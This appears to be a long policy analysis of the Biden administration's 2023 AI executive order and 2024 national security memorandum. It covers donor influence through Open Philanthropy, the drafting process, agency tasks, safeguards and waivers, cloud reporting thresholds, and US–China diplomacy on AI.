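No published email, grant condition or witness shows Open Philanthropy telling Matheny, Alstott or Buchanan what to propose. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend its gifts to RAND. It would have had little need to instruct him, since its note on the April 2023 gift said it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work" at an intelligence research agency, at CSET and in the White House. It also filed the gift under potential risks from advanced AI, so RAND almost certainly knew what its donor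 cared about.

The Washington Examiner, in an otherwise critical article, acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Nevo made a similar point about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and now puts great weight on preventing an AI catastrophe. Until recently, he said, effective altruists were one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone who had been in the field for long had probably met some of them. Open Philanthropy belongs to the same movement, and many of the connections that look suspicious on a chart would exist in any small field with one very large donor.

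Still, a donor can change policy without changing anyone's mind. Open Philanthropy's first grant launched CSET in January 2019, and two years later Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan, all associated with the centre, were moving into the White House. Open Philanthropy had given people with certain concerns time to develop detailed proposals, so they had some ready when officials wanted them. People who worried more about biased hiring software, or who thought the danger exaggerated, had no comparable donor in national security. This kind of influence is legal and fairly open, and it seems to be the best-supported part of the critics' case.

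Buchanan told ChinaTalk that technical knowledge, whether an official's or a think tank's, matters a great deal in policymaking because subjects such as the chip supply chain are so complicated. In the same conversation, he said that money and corporate lobbying also shape policy, and described them as partly legitimate and partly a "corrosion of national security interests". He was thinking of companies such as Nvidia. A foundation that pays for the expertise also has some influence, even if it sells nothing.

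Buchanan was already arguing for controls on AI hardware in 2019 and 2020, before Anthropic existed, which is evidence against the claim that Moskovitz's investment in the company produced his opinions. Open Philanthropy was funding CSET by then, however, and Buchanan's 2017 primer had said little about compute, so a determined sceptic could suspect that the people he worked with had influenced him. Buchanan credits the technical evidence, and the scaling results were striking enough to persuade many people who had never received a grant.

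### Whether Anthropic benefited

Cruz argued that the order's reporting rules would protect established AI companies from new competitors. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* reports that David Sacks, the Trump White House's AI adviser, later accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company used talk of danger to get rules that suited it. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, called the criticism "perplexing".

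The reporting rules are a poor example of regulatory capture, because start-ups below the threshold had nothing to report and even companies above it had little paperwork.

Anthropic more plausibly benefited in less direct ways. It had presented itself as unusually careful about safety, and government interest in testing models made that reputation more valuable. It could also have hoped that the reporting requirements would lead to stricter rules, which are easier for a rich company to meet than a poor one. Nobody has measured either effect, and the order did not last long enough to show whether stricter rules would follow.

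The chip controls did more for Anthropic, and they are the Washington Examiner's main example. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips to China, so it could expect to gain from rules that make chips scarce there. It wrote to the Trump administration shortly after the inauguration, urging it to keep the controls. However, OpenAI and Google's AI developers stood to gain in much the same way, and the officials who proposed the policy had reasons unrelated to any one company. RAND's help with the order is not evidence about the chip controls, which came out a year earlier.

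### Buchanan's later work for Anthropic

Buchanan left the White House in January 2025. In the ChinaTalk interview, recorded late that year, he discussed a paper in which Anthropic accused China of using AI to carry out key parts of a hacking operation autonomously. He disclosed that "I do some advising for Anthropic and other cyber and AI companies," but said he had no involvement in the paper. He has not said publicly when the advising began, what he is paid or exactly what he does.

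Federal law would have barred him from working on a matter that directly and predictably affected Anthropic while he was negotiating a job with it. There is no evidence that he did such work. A former official may never represent someone else before the government in a specific case, such as a contract or a grant, that he handled personally in office. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for one year after leaving. These limits do not cover most advice given inside a company.

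Buchanan's advisory work for Anthropic is weak evidence about who influenced the order in 2023, since he disclosed it two years after Biden signed. Officials may well go easier on companies that could employ them later, but almost any AI company, including those that disliked the chip controls, would have wanted a former White House adviser. The work is more relevant to what he says now about chips and to his recommendation that the government adopt frontier models faster, which would also benefit Anthropic.

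## How the 2024 memorandum was drafted and what it ordered

The 2023 order's rules on the government's own use of AI did not cover national security systems, the computer systems that agencies use for military, intelligence and classified work. Section 4.8 required a separate memorandum for these. It directed the national security adviser, Sullivan, and the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed, to oversee an interagency process and submit a draft to the president within 270 days. The memorandum had to guide the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, set safeguards for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and respond to adversaries' use of AI.

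### From a proposal in July to a signature in October

The 270 days ended on 26 July 2024. MeriTalk (2024), a news site that covers government technology, reported that the NSC had delivered the memorandum to Biden by the deadline. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), published the same day, claimed that agencies had completed all the order's 270-day tasks on schedule. Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October, 90 days later.

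In December Buchanan told CSIS that the administration had finished "100 percent" of the order's tasks on time, including the memorandum. This is correct under the wording of section 4.8, which required only that a proposal reach the president within 270 days and set no deadline for signing it. But the achievement is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody outside the government could see how finished the July text was.

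The White House does not seem to have explained the three-month gap. Aram Gavoor, an associate dean at George Washington University's law school, offered an explanation in Frazier, Gavoor and Patja's *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (2024), a Lawfare podcast. He thought an October date was reasonable because officials had to finish the memorandum, a companion framework and a classified document. He was inferring this as an outsider, but the text partly supports him. The NSC's Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, had to approve the framework, and a separate group of government lawyers was working on AI at the same time.

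In July, more than a dozen outside groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote to Sullivan and other officials asking for strong safeguards, according to a news agency report carried by SpaceDaily. The July draft is not public, so it is impossible to tell whether the letter changed anything.

### Who wrote it

Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, thanked colleagues from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the NSC for their "blood, sweat, toil, and tears". He named none of them and did not mention the chief of staff's office. The NSC probably led the drafting, since it delivered the text to Biden and one of its senior staff, Maher Bitar, was publicly describing its contents by June 2024. Two officials briefed reporters anonymously on the evening before the release.

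Tarun Chhabra is the most likely person to have managed the work, because he coordinated technology policy at the NSC. According to his Aspen Security Forum biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, he coordinated strategy towards China on AI and several other technologies, and led policy on export controls and investment. The biography does not mention the memorandum, so his part in the drafting is an inference from his job.

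The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to follow the resulting policy, and several provisions suit them. Their officials keep all their existing authority. The framework leaves autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon directive. Each agency grants its own exceptions to the safeguards, and the chief AI officers of the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, chair the group that coordinates the work. Powerful departments usually insist on terms like these during clearance, though the NSC may have offered them from the start.

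The memorandum also gave the National Economic Council 180 days to assess the strengths and weaknesses of the American AI industry. The council's director, Lael Brainard, drew attention to the memorandum's consequences for economic policy in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum (NSM)* (2024), issued on the day of the signing.

Buchanan was working on the memorandum by June 2024, as he told the Washington AI Network, and he later explained its reasoning at length. Its emphasis on computing power matches what he argued in print in 2020, but Chhabra and others at the NSC held the same view. He is most closely connected with the passage on energy, which gives a task to the office where he worked.

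### A change within AI

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) describes "a paradigm shift within the AI field" that has taken place mostly outside government. The shift was from one kind of AI to another. For about a decade, military and intelligence agencies had mainly used supervised learning, in which developers train a program for one task on examples that people have labelled, such as aerial photographs with every vehicle marked. A large language model can do many tasks that nobody trained it for separately, such as summarising a report, translating an intercepted message and writing computer code.

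Buchanan told CSIS that Pentagon officials could truthfully say they had been doing AI for a long time. They had funded research from the 1960s to the 1980s and used supervised learning constantly. He thought this was good but "not enough", because the methods had changed. When he and his CSIS host, Gregory Allen, wrote about AI at Harvard in 2016 and 2017, neither mentioned the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

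The memorandum concludes that if one general model can replace many specialised tools, agencies should share models and the computers that run them instead of each buying its own. Sharing also saves money, because general models cost much more to train and run. On Frazier and colleagues' podcast, Gavoor gave an example he had heard from Sullivan of how this might affect weapons. The body of a guided missile may stay the same for years, but the military might want to update its software every month to keep up with an enemy's electronic jamming, which is much more often than government buying rules are designed to handle.

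The memorandum also attributes recent AI progress to better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing investment and larger data sets, and finds "little sign" that these causes are weakening. Sullivan was more guarded in his speech about whether progress would continue. He described a range of expert opinion, from continued exponential growth to a plateau, and said that policy had to work for every outcome in that range. Most of the memorandum's orders would be sensible whether progress continues or plateaus, but its urgency makes more sense if progress continues.

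Buchanan said that AI was the first revolutionary technology the Defense Department had not funded, a stronger claim than the memorandum makes. The memorandum states that national security institutions pioneered radar, nuclear propulsion and the Global Positioning System, and that private companies now hold much of the computing power and expertise in AI. Sullivan said the government had paid for a large share of AI research in the twentieth century, which Buchanan has also acknowledged. Buchanan's claim is therefore best read as referring to the recent large models.

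Either way, the agencies have to obtain the technology from companies that can decline to sell it. Some technology workers had objected to military projects, and Gavoor suspected that the drafters included so much about responsible use partly to reassure people like them.

The memorandum's definition of a frontier model relies on public benchmarks or similar assessments and sets no computing threshold, unlike the reporting rules in the 2023 order. The definition won't go out of date as algorithms improve, but it is too vague for a company to determine whether it has a legal duty. The drafters could accept the vagueness because the memorandum imposed no duties on companies.

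### Comparisons with the early Cold War

CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* reports that, according to American officials, early strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space directly inspired the memorandum. It gives the example of NSC-68, a 1950 paper that recommended a huge military build-up in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. When Allen raised the comparison, Buchanan declined to put his own team's work "in that category", but he said AI was as important as the earlier technologies.

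The AI memorandum resembles NSC-68 mostly in its ambition. NSC-68 called for a great deal of spending, and Congress provided it after war broke out in Korea a few months later. The AI memorandum applies only as far as existing funds allow. On the day of its release, Sullivan complained that federal spending on non-military research had fallen that year, and he asked Congress to pay for what the memorandum required. The memorandum was also written largely for publication. NSC-68 remained secret for 25 years, while the AI memorandum was public on the first day except for an annex mainly about threats from adversaries.

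Kevin Frazier, the podcast's host, asked Gavoor whether the memorandum was another NSC-68 or just a polite statement that AI mattered. Gavoor said it would depend on how long the policy stayed in place. That is a sensible test, but it was hard to meet for a memorandum signed twelve days before a presidential election.

### What each agency had to do

Biden addressed the memorandum to 26 officials, from the vice president to the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Its main tasks included these:

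| Who | Task | Deadline after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence | Set up a working group on buying AI | 30 days |
| Chief AI officers of the main security agencies | Form a group to coordinate their policies | 45 days |
| National security adviser | Meet agencies about faster visas for people working with sensitive technologies | 90 days |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Become able to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities | 120 days |
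| Energy Department | Seek to become able to test models for nuclear and radiological dangers | 120 days |
| AI Safety Institute | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | 180 days |
| Chief of staff's office | Coordinate faster approval of data centres and their power supply | None |

Every deadline of 90 days or more fell after Biden left office, the earliest of them by two days.

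The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, which Harris had announced a year earlier, the government's main point of contact for AI developers on testing. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter". The memorandum gave the institute a clear role among the agencies, but only Congress could have given it a permanent legal basis.

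The institute was to lead unclassified testing of frontier models, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. Its first tests also had to examine whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. The memorandum set a target of two models, which was modest because the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute also had to write guidance for developers. According to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the guidance had to cover harassment and impersonation as well as weapons, and explain how to check that safeguards work.

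All of this was voluntary for the companies. If the institute or another agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would tell the developer and recommend changes, but it could not require them. A reporter on the press call asked whether the administration wanted to turn such voluntary commitments into firm rules. An official replied that Congress was considering various proposals and that the memorandum was about the government's own commitments.

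Some tests had to be secret because checking whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon means comparing its answers with classified information. The memorandum therefore assigned the Energy Department, which already holds that information, to lead the nuclear tests. The department had to test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might bring out hidden abilities, and to finish within 30 days of receiving a usable copy. The memorandum gave the equivalent task for hacking to the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks.

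Classified work on biology and chemistry was to move more slowly. The Energy Department, the Homeland Security Department and the institute had 210 days to write a plan for it. They were also told to make sure that nobody could mistake the tests for weapons development. The United States has promised by treaty not to develop biological weapons, so a secret programme studying how well AI can help make them could easily alarm other governments.

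Buchanan argued that companies wanted this help. He told CSIS that employees at AI companies had admitted they knew little about biology and were grateful for government expertise. This is plausible, since the agencies have secrets that no company could lawfully obtain, but companies also benefit from being able to say that the government has tested their product.

The procurement working group had 210 days to recommend changes that would speed up AI purchases, let agencies share systems, and help companies without experienced contracting teams compete. Gavoor thought this was the memorandum's most underrated part. But the recommendations would go to the council that maintains the government's purchasing rules, and the council only had to "consider proposing" amendments. The CSIS explainer pointed out that officials had known about the obstacles in hiring, contracting and security rules for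 years and had made little progress on them.

**Immigration.** The memorandum made it a national security priority to bring skilled AI workers to the United States. It ordered the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal powers to attract these workers, and called for officials to consider narrowing the grounds for extra security checks on visa applicants. It could not create more visas or green cards, so Sullivan asked Congress to do that, as Biden had for years.

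**Energy.** Under the memorandum, the chief of staff's office was to coordinate efforts to simplify permits, approvals and incentives for data centres, and for the power plants, transmission lines and data cables that serve them. This went beyond the study Allen described. Sullivan said the country needed to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years. Total US generating capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts at the time, so at the upper end, by the explainer's estimate, AI might use as much as a quarter of American electricity.

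Buchanan told CSIS that he was worried about electricity for large models, but not really about money, chips or data. He was worried because total American demand for electricity had barely grown for about 25 years and the country had lost the habit of building. He insisted that faster permits did not mean lower environmental or labour standards. The drafters could hardly have used a stronger verb than "coordinate", since the White House controlled neither the money nor many of the permits. Giving the job to the chief of staff's office as well as the Energy Department at least showed other agencies that the White House cared about it.

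### The companion framework

The safeguards are mainly in a second document published the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It is the national security counterpart of rules that the Office of Management and Budget issued for civilian agencies in March 2024. The memorandum concentrates on frontier models, but the framework covers all AI, including simpler systems and, as DataGuidance notes, existing ones.

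The administration kept the two documents separate so that officials could change the safeguards without asking the president to sign a new memorandum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the AI Bill of Rights, approved of this in a collection of expert reactions published by the legal forum Just Security (2024). Keeping the documents separate would let the rules keep up with the technology, but could also let a later group of deputies weaken them quietly.

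The framework bans some uses outright. Agencies may not use AI with the aim of unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer, or to target people solely because they have exercised their constitutional rights. Some systems that claim to detect emotions are also banned. Agencies may not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes the nuclear rule as a restatement of the administration's existing position and suggests that American officials had probably raised the subject with China in Geneva.

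For other weapons, the framework defers to Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. When a reporter on the press call asked whether the United States would join a proposed ban on lethal autonomous weapons, the officials cited the directive and a non-binding declaration on military AI but did not answer the question.

The "high-impact" category falls between banned and ordinary uses, and covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, rights, privacy or safety. For example, before an intelligence agency uses a program to suggest names for a terrorist watchlist, it has to weigh the expected benefits against the risks, check the quality of the data, test the program and reduce any unlawful discrimination. It must also train the staff who use the program and keep monitoring the results. The agency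 then lists the program in a yearly inventory of high-impact systems, which it sends to the national security adviser.

The agency can skip some of these steps with a waiver from its chief AI officer. According to the CSIS explainer, one ground for a waiver is that a safeguard "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision and has to review every waiver each year. Agencies must also report their waivers to the national security adviser and publish the total number, though the public may not learn what the waivers were for.

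### Secrecy, waivers and self-policing

Civil liberties specialists gave the administration credit for writing rules at all. AI policies, including the AI Bill of Rights, had long made an exception for national security. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted in Just Security that the EU's AI Act had not addressed national security either. Her main complaint was that officials would do the work "almost entirely behind closed doors". Outsiders could not tell which programmes came under the national security rules and which under the civilian ones.

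Patel also found most of the bans very narrow. An agency may not target a person "solely" for something like protected speech, but it can usually find a second reason. She was more interested in the high-impact list, which covered facial recognition and social media monitoring in the United States, watchlists, and decisions about refugees and asylum. For these uses, the framework added a welcome requirement to check whether the data suited the purpose.

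Patel had doubts about enforcement because the framework relies on privacy and civil rights officials inside each agency. The Department of Homeland Security already had two offices for this work, and she wrote that they had consistently failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. They had weak powers and little support from the department's leaders. She wanted technical staff assigned to oversight and an outside body to review the agencies, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

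Two former White House national security officials agreed that the memorandum lacked independent oversight. Brianna Rosen warned that the intelligence agencies would be "grading [their] own homework" if they both granted waivers and oversaw them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, described national security AI as a "double black box", because the algorithms are hard to understand and the agencies use them in secret. She noted that the memorandum required reports to the president and the national security adviser but none to Congress. She suggested that the NSC lead an interagency review of high-impact operations, much as the government reportedly does for targeted killings and offensive hacking.

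Officials on the White House press call answered some of these concerns in advance. A reporter cited AI Now Institute research warning that commercial models make things up, raise false alarms and may contain Americans' personal data. An official replied that agencies would have to certify systems before using them, that most early uses would be trials, and that lawyers were working on new legal questions as they came up. These checks and the whistleblower protections were real, but all of them were inside the executive branch. Congress's intelligence committees could still demand information under their ordinary powers, but only if they knew what to ask for.

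The NSC probably could not have persuaded the intelligence agencies to accept outside review of individual operations. Requiring a report to the intelligence committees would have been much easier, and the drafters could have kept it from the public. Trump's replacement policy of June 2026 did not fill the gap. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the policy placed accountability for AI within the military chain of command.

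Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, counted seven uses in the memorandum of a phrase about protecting "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety". He wrote in Just Security that a reader might forget that the document's purpose was to put AI into every part of the country's military, intelligence and law enforcement work. The White House's fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), likewise describes the memorandum as designed to "galvanize" the government's adoption of AI.

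### Whether safeguards speed up adoption

Critics on the other side feared that the safeguards would slow agencies down. Gavoor had seen some agencies struggle with the civilian rules, which instructed them to feel comfortable using AI but also to test it heavily. The national security agencies faced a similar list of precautions and a stronger push to adopt the most advanced systems. An official with a useful idea and a tight deadline might see the high-impact requirements and decide not to use AI.

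The administration replied that safeguards would make adoption faster. Sullivan said in his speech that "uncertainty breeds caution." An official on the press call said that agencies experiment less when they don't know what the law and policy allow. The CSIS explainer adds that civil servants worry about breaking a rule they have never heard of. With a list of banned uses, they know that the rest is permitted, and an approval process gives them someone to ask. Conrad Stosz, who had worked on AI policy at the Office of Management and Budget and then at the AI Safety Institute, called the guardrails critical to rapid innovation in a post quoted by GovCIO's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*.

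Buchanan used the same argument to answer the panellist who thought the order and the memorandum seemed to come from different administrations. He told CSIS that people saw a conflict between the documents because they disagreed about whether safety slows technology down. He believed that "you can go faster when you go safer", and his best evidence was the early railways, which Sullivan had also mentioned. Accidents were common until companies and the government agreed on safety standards, after which trains ran faster and more safely. He said the same was true of aviation.

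The railways do show that safety equipment can make a technology faster, since good brakes let a driver travel at a speed that would otherwise be reckless. Buchanan described such standards as "usually non-regulatory", but Congress required American railways to fit air brakes and automatic couplers in 1893, and aircraft makers need government certification before they can sell an airliner. His examples are better evidence for compulsory safety rules than for the voluntary testing he was defending.

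The argument that safeguards speed adoption is also stronger for some safeguards than for others. Testing a model's reliability helps a commander decide whether to trust it, so it may well lead to earlier use. Clear legal guidance can do the same for a nervous official. But a ban on targeting people for their opinions does not make any agency faster, and checking a watchlist program for discrimination takes time. Those rules are worth having because they protect people. The drafters knew that some safeguards would slow agencies down, since they allowed waivers, which no agency would need if safeguards always sped up its work.

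There is little evidence about what happened in practice. The framework gave agencies 180 days to put the safeguards in place, and Trump became president before that deadline. In June 2026 he ordered a sweeping revision of the Biden-era rules on military AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). His order suggests that his administration did not think the rules helped speed things up.

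The panellist was right that the two documents have different purposes. Most of the 2023 order concerns what AI may do to patients, tenants, workers and consumers, and it mainly directs agencies to prevent or study harm. The memorandum starts from the danger that the United States will adopt AI too slowly. It treats agencies mainly as users of AI, and it largely omits the older kinds of AI behind most of the order's examples of discrimination.

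But much of this is explained by the memorandum's different subject, since the order itself had asked for a text on how national security agencies should adopt AI. The framework continues the order's approach to the government's own use of AI, with similar safeguards, chief AI officers and inventories. Venkatasubramanian, who had more reason than most to notice a betrayal of the AI Bill of Rights, thought the protections went "a lot further" than the law strictly required. He was less sure about the exceptions, and answered "kind of, maybe" when he asked himself whether the memorandum would meaningfully restrict the agencies.

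Buchanan's other answer, that the same people wrote both documents, is only partly true. He worked on both, and Reed and Sullivan shared responsibility for the process that produced the memorandum. But Elizabeth Kelly, a lead drafter of the order, left the White House for the AI Safety Institute in February 2024, more than five months before the NSC sent its proposal to Biden.

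## How competition with China appears in the two documents

Neither the 2023 order nor the public text of the 2024 memorandum mentions China. The only foreign country the order names is the United Kingdom, in a sentence about a prize for privacy technology, and the memorandum's public text names none. The documents refer to competition with China only in vaguer terms, although the administration had restricted chip sales to China since 2022 and officials talked freely about the country when they presented the memorandum.

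### Counting the words

The table shows how often a few terms appear in AGORA's copy of the order and in the memorandum Biden signed. The counts include section headings but not the documents' titles.

| Term | 2023 order | 2024 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| "China", "Chinese" or "PRC" | 0 | 0 |
| "Competitors", meaning foreign states | 1 | 6 |
| "Competitors", meaning businesses | 2 | 0 |
| "Adversary" or "adversaries" | 1 | 2 |
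| "Leadership" | 7 | 7 |

Both documents use the word "leadership" seven times, but the order is about twice as long as the memorandum, and only four of its uses are about America's role in the world. Of the other three, one is in the title of a 1980 civil rights order and two concern the management of federal agencies. Under the order's broad definition, American leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and includes building and sharing safeguards.

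The order mentions foreign competitors once, in a promise to cooperate with other nations, "including our competitors", to promote principles of AI safety. The word "adversaries" appears only in section 4.8, which told officials to use the later memorandum to address hostile uses of AI.

The memorandum is blunter about competition than the executive order. It says the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it does not adopt AI with "responsible speed". It also says these competitors are trying hard to catch up and may soon spend more on research than American developers can match without government help. It accuses them of stealing American science and warns that they may tamper with AI systems. But it also asks the State Department for guidance on engaging with competitors, as part of a strategy on international norms due in February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

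The memorandum discusses rivals more than the executive order does, partly because it directs military and intelligence agencies, while the order covers areas such as health care and housing. The memorandum's classified annex is mainly about adversaries, so the drafters wrote more about them than the public text shows. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), one official said that failing to adopt AI could expose the country to "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China".

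No drafter has explained why the memorandum does not name China. The administration was generally willing to do so, and its 2022 National Security Strategy discussed China at length. Perhaps the drafters wanted orders that would apply to any hostile state, or did not want to embarrass the diplomats who were then talking to Beijing about AI.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Under the chip controls, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them from American cloud providers. Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule requiring these providers to tell the department whenever a foreign customer used their service to train a large model that might be useful for malicious hacking. Each report had to identify the customer and disclose the training run.

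Some customers buy cloud services through foreign resellers, so the order covered these resellers as well. A provider would have to cut off any reseller that did not report such training runs. Under a second rule, due within 180 days, resellers would have to check their foreign customers' identities and keep records of the customers' payment methods and internet addresses.

The legal basis explains the odd emphasis on hacking. The order used the Defense Production Act for its domestic reporting rules, but here it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Barack Obama had declared one over foreign hacking in 2015. Trump used it on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, to call for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and Biden's order extended that effort to AI. The rule therefore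 applied to every foreign customer, and a provider would have had to report a Japanese drug company on the same terms as a Chinese military contractor.

The interim threshold was very high. A model counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and the customer trained it on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. American developers had to report if they met either condition. DeepSeek's V3 shows how much the foreign rule would have missed. By the company's account, V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and read 14.8 trillion tokens. With the usual six operations per parameter per token, that gives

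6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on an American cloud without triggering a report.

The order required Commerce to revise the definition as necessary, so Commerce could have lowered the threshold. The rule would still have required providers only to report customers, not to refuse them, and it would not have covered foreign cloud companies that owned their own Nvidia chips. Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

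It is unclear who suggested the provision. Buchanan's two subjects were hacking and computing power, which makes him a plausible supporter, but Trump's 2021 order already contained the basic idea of checking foreign cloud customers.

### Protecting chips, people and model weights

The memorandum devotes a subsection to foreign spying on American AI. It says foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American work, and it lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and hacking as methods competitors have used.

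The 2024 memorandum introduces the term "critical technical artifacts" for the material most important to protect, meaning information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's abilities. With today's methods, a model's weights always qualify, and its training data and code sometimes do. The memorandum requires the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would give the investor access to such material or to unpublished training techniques. An investor with a board seat may be able to obtain them without hacking. The memorandum warns about countries that make companies hand over technology or store data locally as a condition of doing business.

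The Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to identify the most important points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways a foreign power could disrupt or compromise them. Agencies then had to reduce those risks. TSMC's factories in Taiwan are presumably among the most important points.

The memorandum says the United States must keep developing the most sophisticated AI semiconductors and building the most advanced data centres, but its public text does not mention export controls. When a reporter asked about them, an official on the press call said that the memorandum stressed, "at a high level", the importance of keeping such policies and adapting to attempts to get round them. Either the official was interpreting general language broadly, or the annex is more explicit about export controls.

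On talent, by contrast, the drafters wanted faster visas and fewer automatic security checks for foreign experts, many of the best of whom are Chinese, though the next subsection warns about insiders who steal secrets. They called for "all appropriate vetting" and evidently judged that the country gains far more from these researchers than it loses to the few who spy. That seems right judging by the industry's dependence on immigrants, which the memorandum acknowledges, but the public text does not weigh the risk of losing talent against the risk of espionage.

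This part of the memorandum doesn't require companies to guard their weights better. In his speech on 24 October 2024, Sullivan promised that the government would give AI developers timely information about hackers and spies. He also said the memorandum made threats to the AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority", which would bring more money and staff. But the public text orders only a 90-day review of intelligence priorities, followed by recommendations. Sullivan may have been describing the annex or the result he expected.

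### Sullivan's public case

Speaking to military officers and officials at the National Defense University in Washington, Sullivan named China eight times, usually as "the PRC". He said American companies led in frontier AI, but that the lead was "not guaranteed". He said rivals wanted to leapfrog American military and intelligence abilities and were unlikely to accept the same limits on how they used AI. He argued that a country with somewhat worse models could still come out ahead by putting them to use sooner, and compared this to a strong team that loses because its best players stay on the bench. He was particularly worried that AI could erode American advantages in space and under the sea that had taken decades to build.

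He also argued that the United States had to offer other countries a better alternative to Chinese technology early on. American companies were competing with Huawei and others to supply digital services abroad. Chinese systems, he said, could enable mass surveillance and leave the countries that bought them open to coercion, and switching later would be expensive. He announced that rules on selling advanced chips around the world would follow, under the slogan "protect and promote".

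The memorandum's attention to computing power matches Buchanan's 2020 article, and Sullivan's remarks on surveillance and repression fit the concern with autocracy in Buchanan's book *The New Fire*. But Biden had described world politics as a contest between democracies and autocracies since 2021, so Sullivan's remarks need not have come from the book.

Other arguments have clearer sources than Buchanan. Sullivan had set the goal of the largest possible lead in a 2022 speech. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, had already made the case for rapid military adoption, urging the Pentagon in March 2021 to be ready for AI by 2025. It also wanted more visas for skilled immigrants. Jason Matheny was a member of the commission, so its ideas could reach the White House directly, without Buchanan. The concern about stolen weights had already appeared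 in the companies' 2023 commitments and in RAND's research.

### Talking to Beijing

The administration negotiated with China about AI throughout this period. On 15 November 2023, sixteen days after signing the order, Biden met Xi Jinping near San Francisco, and they agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Sullivan recalled in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the US* that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal for the two presidents.

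The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Buchanan. A month later he told the Washington AI Network that the meeting had been "very candid" and "very constructive". Diplomats tend to say "candid" when the two sides have disagreed, and the Chinese government said afterwards that it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Buchanan said the talks would not change the chip controls, because China was using advanced chips to modernise its military and abuse human rights. Sullivan called Geneva an "initial conversation", but no second round is known to have taken place before Biden left office.

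The two governments found it easier to agree at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. Buchanan was pleased, remarking that it is hard to get 193 countries to agree on the colour of the sky. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to develop AI. Neither resolution is binding, and the American one leaves out military uses. By the time Sullivan spoke, more than 50 countries had endorsed a separate American declaration on military AI, but China had not.

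The one military understanding came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first joint statement of its kind. The United States made no new concession, because the framework published with the memorandum three weeks earlier already forbade agencies to take humans out of such decisions. Neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command systems to verify compliance. The statement still has some value, because officials in both countries can cite it if a general proposes to automate a launch.

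Checking a broader agreement would be even harder. Sullivan told PBS that missiles and warheads are much easier to count than AI capabilities, though he still wanted Trump and Xi to agree to talks like those in Geneva. Measuring computing power might partly solve the problem, because chips are physical objects that inspectors could count in a data centre. But as better algorithms do more with fewer chips, inspectors could infer less about AI capabilities from the count.

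### The argument over the race

In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), a March 2025 podcast interview, Klein pressed Buchanan on why the United States had to reach artificial general intelligence before China. Buchanan expected it to bring large economic, military and intelligence advantages, and he thought American leadership was fundamental to national security. He borrowed John F. Kennedy's argument, from a 1962 speech on going to the moon, that technology has no conscience of its own and that the United States could help decide whether space became peaceful only if it was preeminent there. Buchanan did not think this ruled out working with China, and he pointed to the order's line about competitors.

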